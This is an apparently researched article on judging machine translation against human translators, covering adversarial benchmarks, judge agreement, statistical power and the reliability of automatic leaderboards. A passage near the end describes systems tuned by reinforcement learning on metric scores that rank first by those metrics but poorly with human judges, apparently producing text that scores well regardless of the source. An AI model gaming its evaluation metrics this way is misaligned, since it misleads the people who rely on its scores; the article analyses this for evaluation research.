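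On some other kinds of text, the measured difference was close to zero. For software messages, PseudoRef scored 0.3 points higher than human translation from scratch, over 295 segments. For news, it scored 0.3 points higher than the corrected machine output, over 437 segments. The true differences could plausibly be up to about 3 points either way, so these results don't establish equality. But PseudoRef was well behind the best systems overall, so it would be surprising if those systems did worse than PseudoRef on news.

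### Newer models have no human opponent yet

Most other comparisons from 2026 use LLMs as judges, and their ratings of human translations can differ sharply from people's. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, mark errors in the 2026 entries before WMT released the human ratings. The model ranked corrected machine output first or second in every language pair that included it. Human translations written from scratch averaged thirteenth place, and the Ligurian one came twentieth.

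Kim and colleagues suggested two explanations. The from-scratch translations might have been less polished, or the model might give higher scores to translations that follow the structure of the source closely and lower scores to a human translator's freer choices. They wrote that only human judgements could decide between these. In the ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, people rated from-scratch translation highest, which makes the second explanation more likely. This doesn't settle the question, because the two analyses cover different sets of languages.

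Parity is hard to judge for models released since the competition. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) tests several of them on 20 of WMT's 2026 language pairs, with two LLMs as judges, but no human translation was among the entries. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.1 and Microsoft's translation service scored 66.5. The highest score, 92.6, went to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the judges.

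## What can be learned from examples chosen because models fail on them?

For its 2025 test set, WMT used a program to predict which texts would be hard. A more drastic method is to try texts on current systems and keep only the ones they get wrong. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark this way. Its first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, which volunteers submitted between May and September 2026. Most are about 20 words long, and 73 per cent are for translation into English. About 5 per cent involve images, audio or video.

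### From a sentence to a test

Each example goes through these steps:

1. A contributor supplies a source text and writes a correct translation of it.
2. The benchmark's website has up to ten systems translate the text.
3. The contributor looks for mistakes and writes one or more *verification rules*, which are conditions that a translation of this particular text must meet.
4. An LLM, the verifier, checks each translation against each rule and answers "pass" or "fail". A translation has to pass every rule.
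5. The website accepts the example only if at most two of the ten systems pass and the contributor's own translation passes.
6. Another contributor who knows both languages checks that the mistakes matter, and that an expert could translate the text correctly from the information given.

One sentence to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is "sestra", which also means "sister" and refers to a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, so in their versions two women hold a men's record. The rule for this example forbids "sestra" or any similar word that implies the nurses are women. The human translation, which starts with the masculine "Dva noví zdravotníci", passes.

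"Zdravotníci" means health workers in general, so a Czech reader no longer learns that the men are nurses. The rule covers only gender and does not detect this loss. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues accept that their rules don't cover every aspect of quality.

In return, the verifier has a much easier job than an ordinary LLM judge. A model that misses the nurses' gender when translating may miss it again when grading, but with the rule it only has to check one word. When asked to score general quality without the rules, Gemma 4, a Google model, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations 83.4 out of 100 and the human ones 78.3.

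### The pass rates and what selection does to them

The results looked very different with Gemma 4 as the verifier. They cover 911 text-only examples, which the researchers picked partly because they were the most difficult.

| Translation | Passed all rules |
|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% |
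| Google Translate | 2.9% |

The choice of verifier changes the pass rates only modestly. Across six verifiers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate ranged from 37.3 to 43.7 per cent, and the pass rate for human translations ranged from 90.0 to 99.9 per cent. The scores date from September 2026 and don't include the newer models that Tencent tested, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

The scores are low largely because of how the examples were selected. If no more than two of ten systems may pass any example, the ten pass rates can't average more than about 20 per cent, however good the systems are. The ten systems on the website average 15 per cent. The results for the 19 other models are more informative, because contributors never saw their output. The best of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 21 per cent, so the examples don't just expose quirks of the ten systems that contributors were trying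 to defeat.

The human score of 99.1 per cent is high for the same kind of reason. An example enters the benchmark only if the human translation passes, and the person who wrote that translation also wrote the rules. The score mainly shows that Gemma 4 nearly always agrees with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier on the website.

Choosing examples because a system fails on them can make it look far worse than an equally reliable human translator. Suppose the human and the system each get 5 per cent of sentences badly wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 10,000 sentences, the system fails on 500, and the human also fails on about 25 of those. On a benchmark made of the other 475 or so, the human would score 100 per cent and the system 0. A benchmark made of the roughly 475 sentences that only the human got wrong would reverse those scores.

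Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and write that it doesn't estimate the quality a typical user would experience. Contributors were trying to make the systems fail, and they made about ten translation attempts, on average, before they had a valid example.

### What independent judges thought

Because the contributors had this advantage, the researchers asked 22 other people, all fluent in both languages of the pairs they scored, to score a sample of 317 examples in 19 language pairs. These annotators used ESA to score the competing translations side by side, first without seeing the verification rules and then with them.

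| Translation | Before seeing the rules | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human lead over Gemini grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. About half of the increase came from lower scores for Gemini, presumably because the rules identified errors that the annotators had missed or thought minor. The rest came from higher scores for the human translations.

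Some correct translations look wrong until someone explains them. In one example, a Japanese social media user complains about "impression zombies", meaning accounts that post spam to collect views. Most systems translated this literally into Spanish as "zombis de impresiones", while the human translator wrote about spam accounts trying to accumulate impressions. An annotator who didn't know the slang could easily think the human translator had made that up.

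The rules may also have biased the annotators. Each contributor wrote the rules after seeing where the machines had failed, so an annotator who reads them learns what the contributor wanted, and the human translation is the one that matches it. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues point out that annotators may have disagreed with contributors about how much a problem mattered. If so, the second gap partly measures the contributors' opinions.

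The first gap is more relevant to human parity because it comes closer to an ordinary test, in which judges see the source and the translations but aren't told where the trap is. Gemini came within 4.4 points of the human translations, even though the texts had entered the benchmark because most systems failed on them and the human succeeded. A smaller study could easily have found no significant difference, which would count as parity under the 2018 definition. The second gap shows how much judges could miss in such a test. Even fluent judges who compared the translations side by side scored Gemini 9 points lower once they knew what to look for.

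Neither gap measures how far apart humans and machines are on ordinary text. Even the second gap is less serious than the pass rates suggest. Gemini's average of 68.1 falls within the 65 to 80 points that the scoring guidelines describe as "good", with nearly all the meaning intact and only minor inaccuracies.

### Models pass when they know the rules

The researchers also put the verification rules into the prompt, and the LLMs' average pass rate rose from 7.3 to 89.8 per cent. The models can therefore nearly always write an acceptable translation, and most of their failures come from misreading the source or not noticing what matters in it.

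Many of the rules contain the answer, so a model that passes with their help didn't necessarily have the knowledge already and just need to be more careful. A Catalan example describes a new employee as "un meló per obrir", literally a melon to be opened, and its rule explains that this means an unknown quantity. A model that passes with that explanation may never have known the idiom. The nurse sentence is different, because any of these models could surely work out that men hold men's records.

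The researchers tried to separate the two by having the models write their own rules before translating, but that raised the average only to 13.0 per cent. A general instruction to think about pitfalls helps a little, but the models mostly fail to identify the relevant one. A user who knows about the pitfall can warn the model, but someone who can't read the source language usually doesn't know it exists.

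The types of examples in the benchmark fit this explanation. An LLM labelled them using categories that linguists had developed, and the most common were metaphors, cultural references, and words with several meanings. For instance, most systems translated the Italian "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. In a Korean conversation at an apple stall, the seller politely calls an elderly customer "grandma", and most systems used "grandma" in the translation, which makes the two sound related.

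In another experiment, an LLM adapted 100 examples to five other target languages. On average, 31 per cent passed both the automatic checks and a human review. Examples built on an idiom in the source tended to pass, because a model that misinterprets a Hindi idiom will mistranslate it into Czech as well as English. Examples that depended on the grammar of the target language often failed. For example, the nurse sentence wouldn't work for Chinese, which has no grammatical gender.

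### Finding hard texts without volunteers

*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for failures. An LLM drew up about 3,000 topics and found passages about them on the web. Three systems translated each passage from English into four languages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the results. The difficulty of a passage is 100 minus its average score.

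Testing every topic thoroughly would take many passages, so at each step the program either tries a new topic at random or takes another passage from the hardest topic so far, up to 25 passages per topic. After about 4,500 passages, 6 per cent of the number needed for full testing, it had found topics almost as hard as the hardest available.

The five hardest topics were all legal. The hardest, the difference between prison and jail, had a difficulty of 39.5. Speech, the hardest part of WMT's 2025 test set, scored 17.3, although its texts were five times as long. In the United States, a jail holds people who are awaiting trial or serving short sentences, but many languages have one everyday word for both places. A human translator would face the same problem, and Xu and colleagues compared only machines.

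Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, start with a real text and replace its words one at a time. They use the same kind of difficulty predictor as WMT's organisers did in 2025. Because the predictor is a neural network, the program can calculate roughly how much each possible replacement would change the estimate. It tries the most promising ones and keeps the versions with the lowest value of

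predicted quality + 20 × grammar penalty + 50 × drift penalty

The grammar penalty is high when a text is ungrammatical, and the drift penalty is high when a version is unlike the others the program is working on. In the better-scoring variant, a second stage then makes the text more fluent. Average translation quality, as measured by the trained metric xCOMET, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Simply asking an LLM for difficult texts gave 0.86.

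Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, automated a method that human testers use. In interviews, seven machine translation specialists said that they usually start with some text and keep changing it until the system makes a bad mistake. In MT-breaker, the automated version, an LLM is given the source text and the system's translation, rewrites the source to make it harder to translate, and repeats this ten times. The program then keeps the version with the worst estimated translation.

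One run began with "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight", apparently written by someone learning to fly. By the third round, "slow flight" had been replaced with "some unusual attitudes" (in aviation, an attitude is the angle of the aircraft), and Gemini's estimate of the Czech translation's quality had fallen from 65 per cent to 40.

All three methods rely on automatic scores, so they can find texts that a metric misjudges instead of texts that are hard to translate. Xu and colleagues saw this happen when they guided the search with a single metric, MetricX. Difficulty rose from 17.3 to 20.1 according to MetricX but fell from 6.5 to 5.7 according to the Gemini judge. Using the average of the two scores reduced the problem.

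### Would anyone write these texts?

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues complain that automatically produced examples are often unnatural and don't reflect what people need to translate. This is largely a fair criticism of generated text. When the MT-breaker researchers directly asked an LLM for something difficult, one result began "The grizzled grackle, having grabbled a grub, gargled a guttural greeting". Kalikman and colleagues' program turned a news sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into one about an odd old man insulting Marta at the market, which a professional probably wouldn't find difficult to translate. Human raters found the program's altered texts somewhat less natural than those from simpler methods. The complaint applies less to the passages that Xu and colleagues took from existing web pages.

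The volunteers' examples aren't always natural either. One asks for a German version of "Thr r nl 4 lft" that also has no vowels. Another includes a bracketed note that the target language should be Japanese instead of French. Most LLMs followed the note, while Google Translate correctly translated it into French along with the rest. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues attribute such examples to the game-like way they collected them.

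MT-breaker tests human translators on texts that nobody selected for human success, which the Last Translation Benchmark can't do. Professionals translated 100 texts of each kind into Czech and 100 into German, and other professionals scored these translations and those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system MT-breaker had targeted. An LLM rated how natural the texts were.

| Source texts | Naturalness (0–100) | Gemini's score | Human score | Left untranslated by humans |
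|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts from WMT 2024 | 92.9 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 0.5% |
| Real texts made harder | 82.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 1.5% |
| Texts invented from nothing | 29.8 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 28.5% |

The human and machine scores are within two points of each other in every row. On the invented texts, the professionals did as badly as the system, even though these scores leave out the texts they declined to translate. The refusal rate was 53 per cent for German and 4 per cent for Czech, so refusals may reflect the translators' patience as much as the texts. When scored by penalties for the marked errors, however, the professionals did better on the invented texts, with 89.2 out of 100 against Gemini's 81.1. On the real texts made harder, they led by only 1.3 points on that measure.

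This makes it seem even more likely that the near-perfect human score on the Last Translation Benchmark results from how the texts were selected. When texts were chosen only because a machine failed to translate them well, independent professionals had no clear advantage on the more natural ones. But this test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, and only two target languages.

Zouhar, Xu and colleagues also warn against using one of their test sets to compare systems, because each set targets the weaknesses of one system and so favours the others. They suggest making a separate set against each system and comparing how badly each system does on the set made against it. The Last Translation Benchmark reduces this problem by requiring most of ten systems to fail on each example, but it still puts those ten at some disadvantage against models that contributors weren't trying to make fail.

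## What makes a comparison with human translators fair?

Even on neutrally chosen texts, a comparison can mislead if the human translation is poor or the judges are unreliable. It can also be too small to support a claim of equality.

### Which translators?

WMT's human translations come from professional agencies, but Kocmi and colleagues warn that they may contain errors. They also may not get the checking that a sworn translation or a published novel would.

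WMT's annotators mark errors in the human translations as well as in the machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected these marks from the MQM evaluations of 2022 to 2024. Between 19 and 87 per cent of the human-translated segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. The 2024 English–German evaluation had two human translations, which came sixth and ninth of 19, so a system ranked between them would have beaten only one of the two professionals.

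LLM judges are a poor way to check the human translations. In 2025, two of them gave the Icelandic human translation the second-lowest of 13 scores, but human judges scored it ten points higher than the best machine translation.

*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of translator matters. The study, a later version of *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), compared GPT-4 with translators at three levels of experience. A junior translator might be a graduate student with a year or two in the industry, and a medium one might have three to five years' experience. Senior translators had at least ten years' experience, an advanced certificate and near-perfect results in the company's quarterly tests. The test used 1,600 sentences and covered translation between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. Experts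 marked errors without knowing who had produced each translation. The table gives error scores adjusted for length, where lower is better, and includes Seamless, an older type of translation system.

| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Seamless | 29.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4 | 20.4 | 3.7 |
| Junior | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Senior | 12.0 | 1.8 |

GPT-4 was close to the junior and medium translators but had twice the senior translators' score for major errors. With only junior translators, the study could have reported near-parity instead of the clear human win it would have reported with only seniors. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the differences between the human translators are the more lasting result.

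More experienced translators do not always score better, however. Between English and Russian, the junior translator had an accuracy penalty of 8.5, while the senior translator and GPT-4 both had 15.8. Each task apparently had only one translator at each level, so some of these differences may reflect individuals and not experience. A fair test would need several translators at each level.

Human translators also make mistakes that a more literal system avoids. One sentence described an athlete called Daley as "entering his 2nd year", and the human translator wrote that Daley was two years old.

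Yan and colleagues banned the translators from using machine translation, although they note that translators now rely on it heavily. The ban makes sense for a test of unaided human skill. But someone choosing between a translation agency and an LLM would want to compare the LLM with the agency's usual product, including any machine help.

### How much do judges agree?

Before the main study, Yan and colleagues asked six experienced translators to choose between GPT-4's version and a professional's for 40 Chinese passages. Only one had a statistically significant preference, for the human. Any two translators agreed 50 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

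Raters can agree much more closely. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), two healthcare professionals rated 100 medical documents translated into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, on a five-point scale. Their agreement coefficients ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. On average, they gave human translations 4.43 and an LLM's translations 4.02, a significant difference.

For most language pairs in WMT's 2025 round, Kocmi and colleagues had every judge score the same sample of translations. They calculated the correlation between judges' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

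| Language pair | Judges | Agreement | Human in top cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | Professional translators | 0.69 | Yes |
| English–Estonian | Professional translators | 0.53 | Yes |
| English–Japanese | Professional translators or linguists | 0.28 | Yes |
| English–Chinese | Professional translators or linguists | 0.23 | No |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.96 | Yes |
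| English–Bhojpuri | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.85 | No |
| English–Ukrainian | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.64 | No |
| English–Serbian | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.57 | No |
| English–Russian | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.36 | No |
| English–Maasai | Bilingual crowd workers | 0.17 | No |
| Czech–Ukrainian | Linguists, researchers and students | 0.35 | No |

Low agreement doesn't always mean the judges were careless. The average scores of the Chinese translations ranged only from 71 to 88, so the judges were often comparing versions of similar quality. The Icelandic averages ranged from 11 to 88, and it is easier to agree that a very bad translation is worse than a good one.

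The human translation did much better where the judges were professionals or linguists. Professionals also judged two further language pairs, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, using MQM. With those included, the human translation reached the top cluster in five of the six pairs judged by professionals or linguists, but in only one of the other nine. That one was Egyptian Arabic, where most systems wrote the wrong variety of the language. This fits the finding by Freitag and colleagues that professionals see a larger gap between human and machine translation than crowd workers do. But the translators and systems also differed between languages, so the judges may not be the cause.

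Two panels of professional translators can evidently reach opposite conclusions about the same translations. For their study of side-by-side judging, Zouhar and colleagues had a new panel rescore nine of the machine translations into Japanese, along with the human one. The human translation had come first in the official results, but the new judges put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of it, by 80.4 to 75.5 when they saw one translation at a time and by 83.2 to 81.3 when they saw three. The choice of texts may explain part of the reversal, since the new panel worked on 97 segments that included no fiction. When the same judge scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 8 to 14 points on average.

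The broadest recent evidence on judges comes from Apple researchers. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, analysed WMT data from 2023 and 2025 and their own MQM annotations for 70 language pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement between the annotators' scores and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. By convention, values below 0.667 don't support even tentative conclusions. Agreement between human annotators was below that threshold for nearly all language pairs and kinds of text, though Almaghout and colleagues accept that the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

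Minor errors caused the most disagreement. In the 2023 data, agreement on which passages contained an error was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on which segments had no errors was 0.10. This disagreement matters more as systems improve, because minor errors increasingly decide which of two good translations scores higher.

Egyptian Arabic was an exception because about 60 per cent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the human judges consistently gave these zero, as their instructions required. Their very high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well they judge ordinary errors. The four LLM judges had the same instruction but gave the Modern Standard Arabic translations high scores.

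LLMs did better elsewhere but were not a reliable replacement for human judges. Almaghout and colleagues compared 44 combinations of language pair and kind of text from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human judges significantly better than the judges agreed with each other in eight combinations, and significantly worse in 20.

### Do judges simply prefer the machine's style?

A large test mostly averages out random disagreement between judges, but not a preference they share. If most judges dislike free translation, adding more segments only measures that dislike more precisely. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that preferences in style or vocabulary could be one reason human translations often missed the top cluster in 2025.

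The second evaluation of WMT's Serbian translations allows a rough check. The reviewer started with the official judges' error marks and found them unreliable. The judges had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also marked entire segments as wrong for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The reviewer therefore re-annotated 40 documents. This table compares the two sets of results on those documents.

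| Translation | Official score | Words marked wrong | Reviewer's score | Words marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 5.3% | 87.4 | 5.8% |
| Human | 86.8 | 19.2% | 86.9 | 7.8% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 86.4 | 5.7% | 85.8 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 2.8% | 82.8 | 8.3% |

The official judges marked almost a fifth of the human translator's words as wrong, over twice as many as the reviewer did, but marked fewer words than the reviewer in all three machine translations. This would be expected if they were penalising the human's freer wording. They may also just have highlighted long passages when they found a single mistake.

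Under the reviewer's scores, the human translation went from seven points behind GPT-4.1 to four points ahead, almost entirely because GPT-4.1's score fell. So the judges' preferences, or their carelessness, could explain why GPT-4.1 beat the human translation in Serbian. They explain Gemini's win less well, because although its lead shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5, the reviewer still marked fewer words as wrong in its translation than in the human one. The reviewer may also have had preferences.

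### When is a tie evidence of equality?

A gap of half a point out of 100 between human and machine translations is evidence of equal quality only if the test is large enough to have high statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when one exists.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated the power of the kind of test that WMT used. They considered two translators so close that a random translation by the weaker one would outscore a random one by the stronger 47 per cent of the time. With about 1,500 segments, the test would detect the difference 81 per cent of the time. With 55 documents, the number in Läubli and colleagues' 2018 retest, it would do so only 8 per cent of the time. (That retest found a significant human lead anyway, because the difference was larger.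 Low power is mainly a problem for studies that report a tie.)

Only 92 of the sentences that judges rated in Microsoft's 2018 study were originally written in Chinese. Rating one sentence repeatedly gives a better estimate of the quality of its translation, but no information about other sentences. In Graham and colleagues' breakdown of the data, the machine outscored the agency's translation on about 45 per cent of these sentences. By the same method, a test with 92 sentences would detect such a difference only about a quarter of the time.

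When Graham and colleagues reran the comparison, the human lead was significant when crowd workers rated segments, but a lead of 2.9 points was not significant when they rated 106 to 114 whole documents. Graham and colleagues recommend using at least 385 different translations. They suggest having judges score segments in order with the document available, which provides context without reducing the sample to a few dozen documents.

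Sample size affects both kinds of test. As a simplified example, suppose judges score a human and a machine translation of each segment, and the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. This is realistic because two professionals scoring the same translation differ by nearly that much on average. The uncertainty in the average difference, its standard error, is then 20 / √n points for n segments.

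| | 100 segments | 400 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2 points | 1 point |
| Chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points | 17% | 52% |
| 90% interval around an observed gap of 0.5 | −2.8 to 3.8 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| Equivalent within 3 points? | Not shown | Yes |

The second row is for an ordinary significance test. If the human translator really is 2 points better, researchers who test 100 segments will miss this 83 per cent of the time, and could then claim parity under the 2018 definition. They would need about 785 segments to detect the gap 80 per cent of the time.

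The last two rows are for an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the translations differ by at least some margin. Ideally, the margin is the smallest difference that would matter to a reader. Here it is 3 points. The researchers calculate the 90 per cent interval around the observed gap and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. A 90 per cent interval gives at most a 5 per cent risk of wrongly claiming equivalence. With an observed gap of 0.5, 400 segments are enough to claim equivalence. In this example, 100 segments would be too few whatever the observed gap, because the interval would be 6.6 points wide and the permitted range is only 6.

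Under the 2018 definition, a small, noisy study is more likely to produce a claim of parity than a large one. An equivalence test removes that advantage because researchers must collect enough data to show equality.

WMT's 2025 round had roughly 200 segments per translation, each scored twice. With the same standard deviation, a test of that size would detect a true 2-point gap 29 per cent of the time. It could show that two translations are within 3 points of each other only if the observed gap were below about 0.7 points. The round was large enough to establish machine translation's 13-point lead in Russian, but not to show that two good translations are equally good.

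### Serious errors and different kinds of text

An equivalence test on average scores can miss a difference in serious errors, because a few bad segments barely change an average. The reviewer's combined Serbian results are a mild example of a total score obscuring errors. The reviewer subtracted the percentage of words with errors from 100 and added the percentage translated exceptionally well. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 96.5, the human 96.4 and GemTrans 96.1, although their error rates were 7.0, 7.8 and 9.6 per cent respectively. GemTrans made up for its extra errors with idiomatic passages, but these would do little to help a reader misled by one of the errors.

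A fair comparison would therefore count serious errors separately, which requires a much larger sample. If judges find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen segments, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 segments from each translator to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing one who makes a serious error in 1 per cent of segments from one who does so in 2 per cent.

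The segments also have to come from enough different documents. Segments from the same story, such as the 85 segments of fiction in WMT's 2025 English test set, share characters, vocabulary and style, so a system that does well on one tends to do well on the others. If the score differences within each of the story's two chapters have a correlation of just 0.1, the 85 segments contain about as much information as 17 independent ones.

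Anyone claiming parity in general should choose the kinds of text in advance and test each one separately, so that a good result on news can't offset a bad one on contracts. With the same 3-point margin and 400 independent segments of each kind, even a system exactly as good as the human translator would pass each test only about 82 per cent of the time. With four kinds of text, it would pass all four tests only 46 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 570 segments of each kind.

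To find out whether noise hurts machines more than people, researchers would need a noisy and a clean version of each text, and human translators who worked from the noisy version, which RoCS-MT's translators did not. They would then compare the gap between machines and people on clean text with the gap on noisy text. If the two gaps vary independently, this takes about twice as many texts as measuring a single gap with the same precision.

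Human translators and machines should also get the same instructions about slang and stretched words, or judges may penalise one of them for following different instructions. In its plans for 2026, WMT considered telling systems when to reproduce features such as "yuhuuuuuu" and "tbh", and human translators would need to be told the same.

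## How far can leaderboard numbers be trusted?

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so most leaderboards rank systems by scores from metrics or LLM judges. WMT's 2025 round shows how much such a ranking can differ from human judgments. Before the human evaluation, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that it might be biased. It placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model from Tencent, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged, but the human judges didn't rank the model first outright in any of them.

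| English to | Rank by automatic scores | Rank range with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 |
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |

Most of these are good results for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the automatic ranking was off by only one place for Russian and Czech. But the ranking was useless for Egyptian Arabic, where human judges gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. They gave the next three systems in the automatic ranking 1.4, 3.2 and 3.7.

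Kocmi and colleagues reported a similar case in 2024. Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, led the automatic ranking, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with human judges.

### How the wrong system came first

For most language pairs, the 2025 ranking combined five scores. Three came from trained metrics: CometKiwi-XL, which uses no reference translation, and MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL, which do. The other two came from GPT-4.1 and Command A, a model from the company Cohere, acting as LLM judges. The organisers put each score on a common scale:

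z = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

They then averaged the five z values with equal weights and rescaled the average so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the total number of systems. Dividing by the distance from the 25th percentile, rather than from the worst score, stops one terrible system from squeezing all the other scores together.

These are the scores for Egyptian Arabic of Shy-hunyuan-MT and of GPT-4.1, the machine that people rated highest:

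| Scored by | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| MetricX-24 (nearer 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.8 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 |
| Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| People | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The LLM judges got the order right, but the trained metrics outnumbered them. The LLM judges also gave about 75 points to translations that people scored at 3. The gap is probably because Shy-hunyuan-MT wrote Modern Standard Arabic, which the human judges were told to reject. CometKiwi-XL receives the source and the translation but nothing that specifies the target language. The LLM judges' prompt did specify it, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent the high scores.

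Leaving text in the source language, a cruder mistake of the same kind, does lower the score. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of the human translations with the original text and scored the result with CometKiwi-XL. The average fell from 0.55 for the unaltered translations to 0.38 when half was source text and 0.23 when all of it was. So the metric can penalise the wrong language when the two languages are as far apart as English and Arabic, but two varieties of Arabic are much closer.

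The wrong variety can't explain the Japanese or Estonian results, where training is the more probable cause. Tencent's team used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model generates several translations of a text, a program scores each one, and training makes the translations with above-average scores more probable. The scores came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in WMT's ranking, and from an LLM judge with a prompt like those of WMT's two LLM judges. The English–Czech results fit this explanation, since all three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both LLM judges and the human evaluation ranked Gemini higher.

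Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested how much such training distorts the metrics. They first measured how well each metric's ranking agreed with people's on all the systems, and then only on systems whose developers were unlikely to have used metrics in training, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. Their measure is soft pairwise accuracy:

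SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Here p_human measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the human scores indicate that the first system of the pair is better, and p_metric measures the same thing using the metric's scores. A metric that can't distinguish between any two systems gets roughly 0.5, and perfect agreement with the human scores gives 1.

When the suspect systems were excluded, the SPA of COMET's 2022 version rose from 0.71 to 0.77. BLEU stayed at 0.77 and GPT-4.1 as a judge stayed at about 0.84, presumably because few developers use either in training. The largest improvement, from 0.57 to 0.68, was for a metric that deliberately scores translations without the source or a reference. This suggests that some of the tuned systems had learned to produce text that scores well regardless of the source.

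Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. That is good advice but hard to follow completely, because scores from different trained metrics tend to agree, so a system tuned on one will probably gain on the rest. The same problem arises when a developer uses a judge to choose between finished translations. Wu and colleagues picked their 2026 entry by having LLMs vote on pairs of candidates, so a high score from a similar LLM judge would be weak evidence that people would like it.

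In 2025 the automatic ranking also decided which systems people evaluated. The organisers chose the eight best systems among those with openly available weights and limited size, then added the best remaining systems to bring the list to about 18. For Egyptian Arabic, the list included nine systems that later scored below 4 but left out Llama 4 Maverick, which might have done better. WMT dropped this filter for 2026.

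### Medicine, speech and other unfamiliar material

Trained metrics, like translation systems, can fail on text unlike their training data. Most of the human scores that metrics learn from come from earlier WMT rounds. To test metrics outside that data, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, had linguists with medical experience mark errors in translated research abstracts. They collected about 25,000 annotations in 11 translation directions.

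They measured agreement between metrics and people with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

| Metric | Usual WMT texts | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (2021, trained on MQM) | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET (2021, trained on direct assessment) | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| BLEURT, another trained metric | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore, not trained on human scores | 0.216 | 0.227 |
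| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 |

The first COMET model's lead over BLEU shrank from 0.19 to 0.04. The lead is more informative than the raw drop, because the two sets of translations differ in quality and some translations are easier to put in order than others. (The comparison assumes that BLEU, which has no training, is equally good on any subject. BLEU's own rise shows that this can't be checked very well.)

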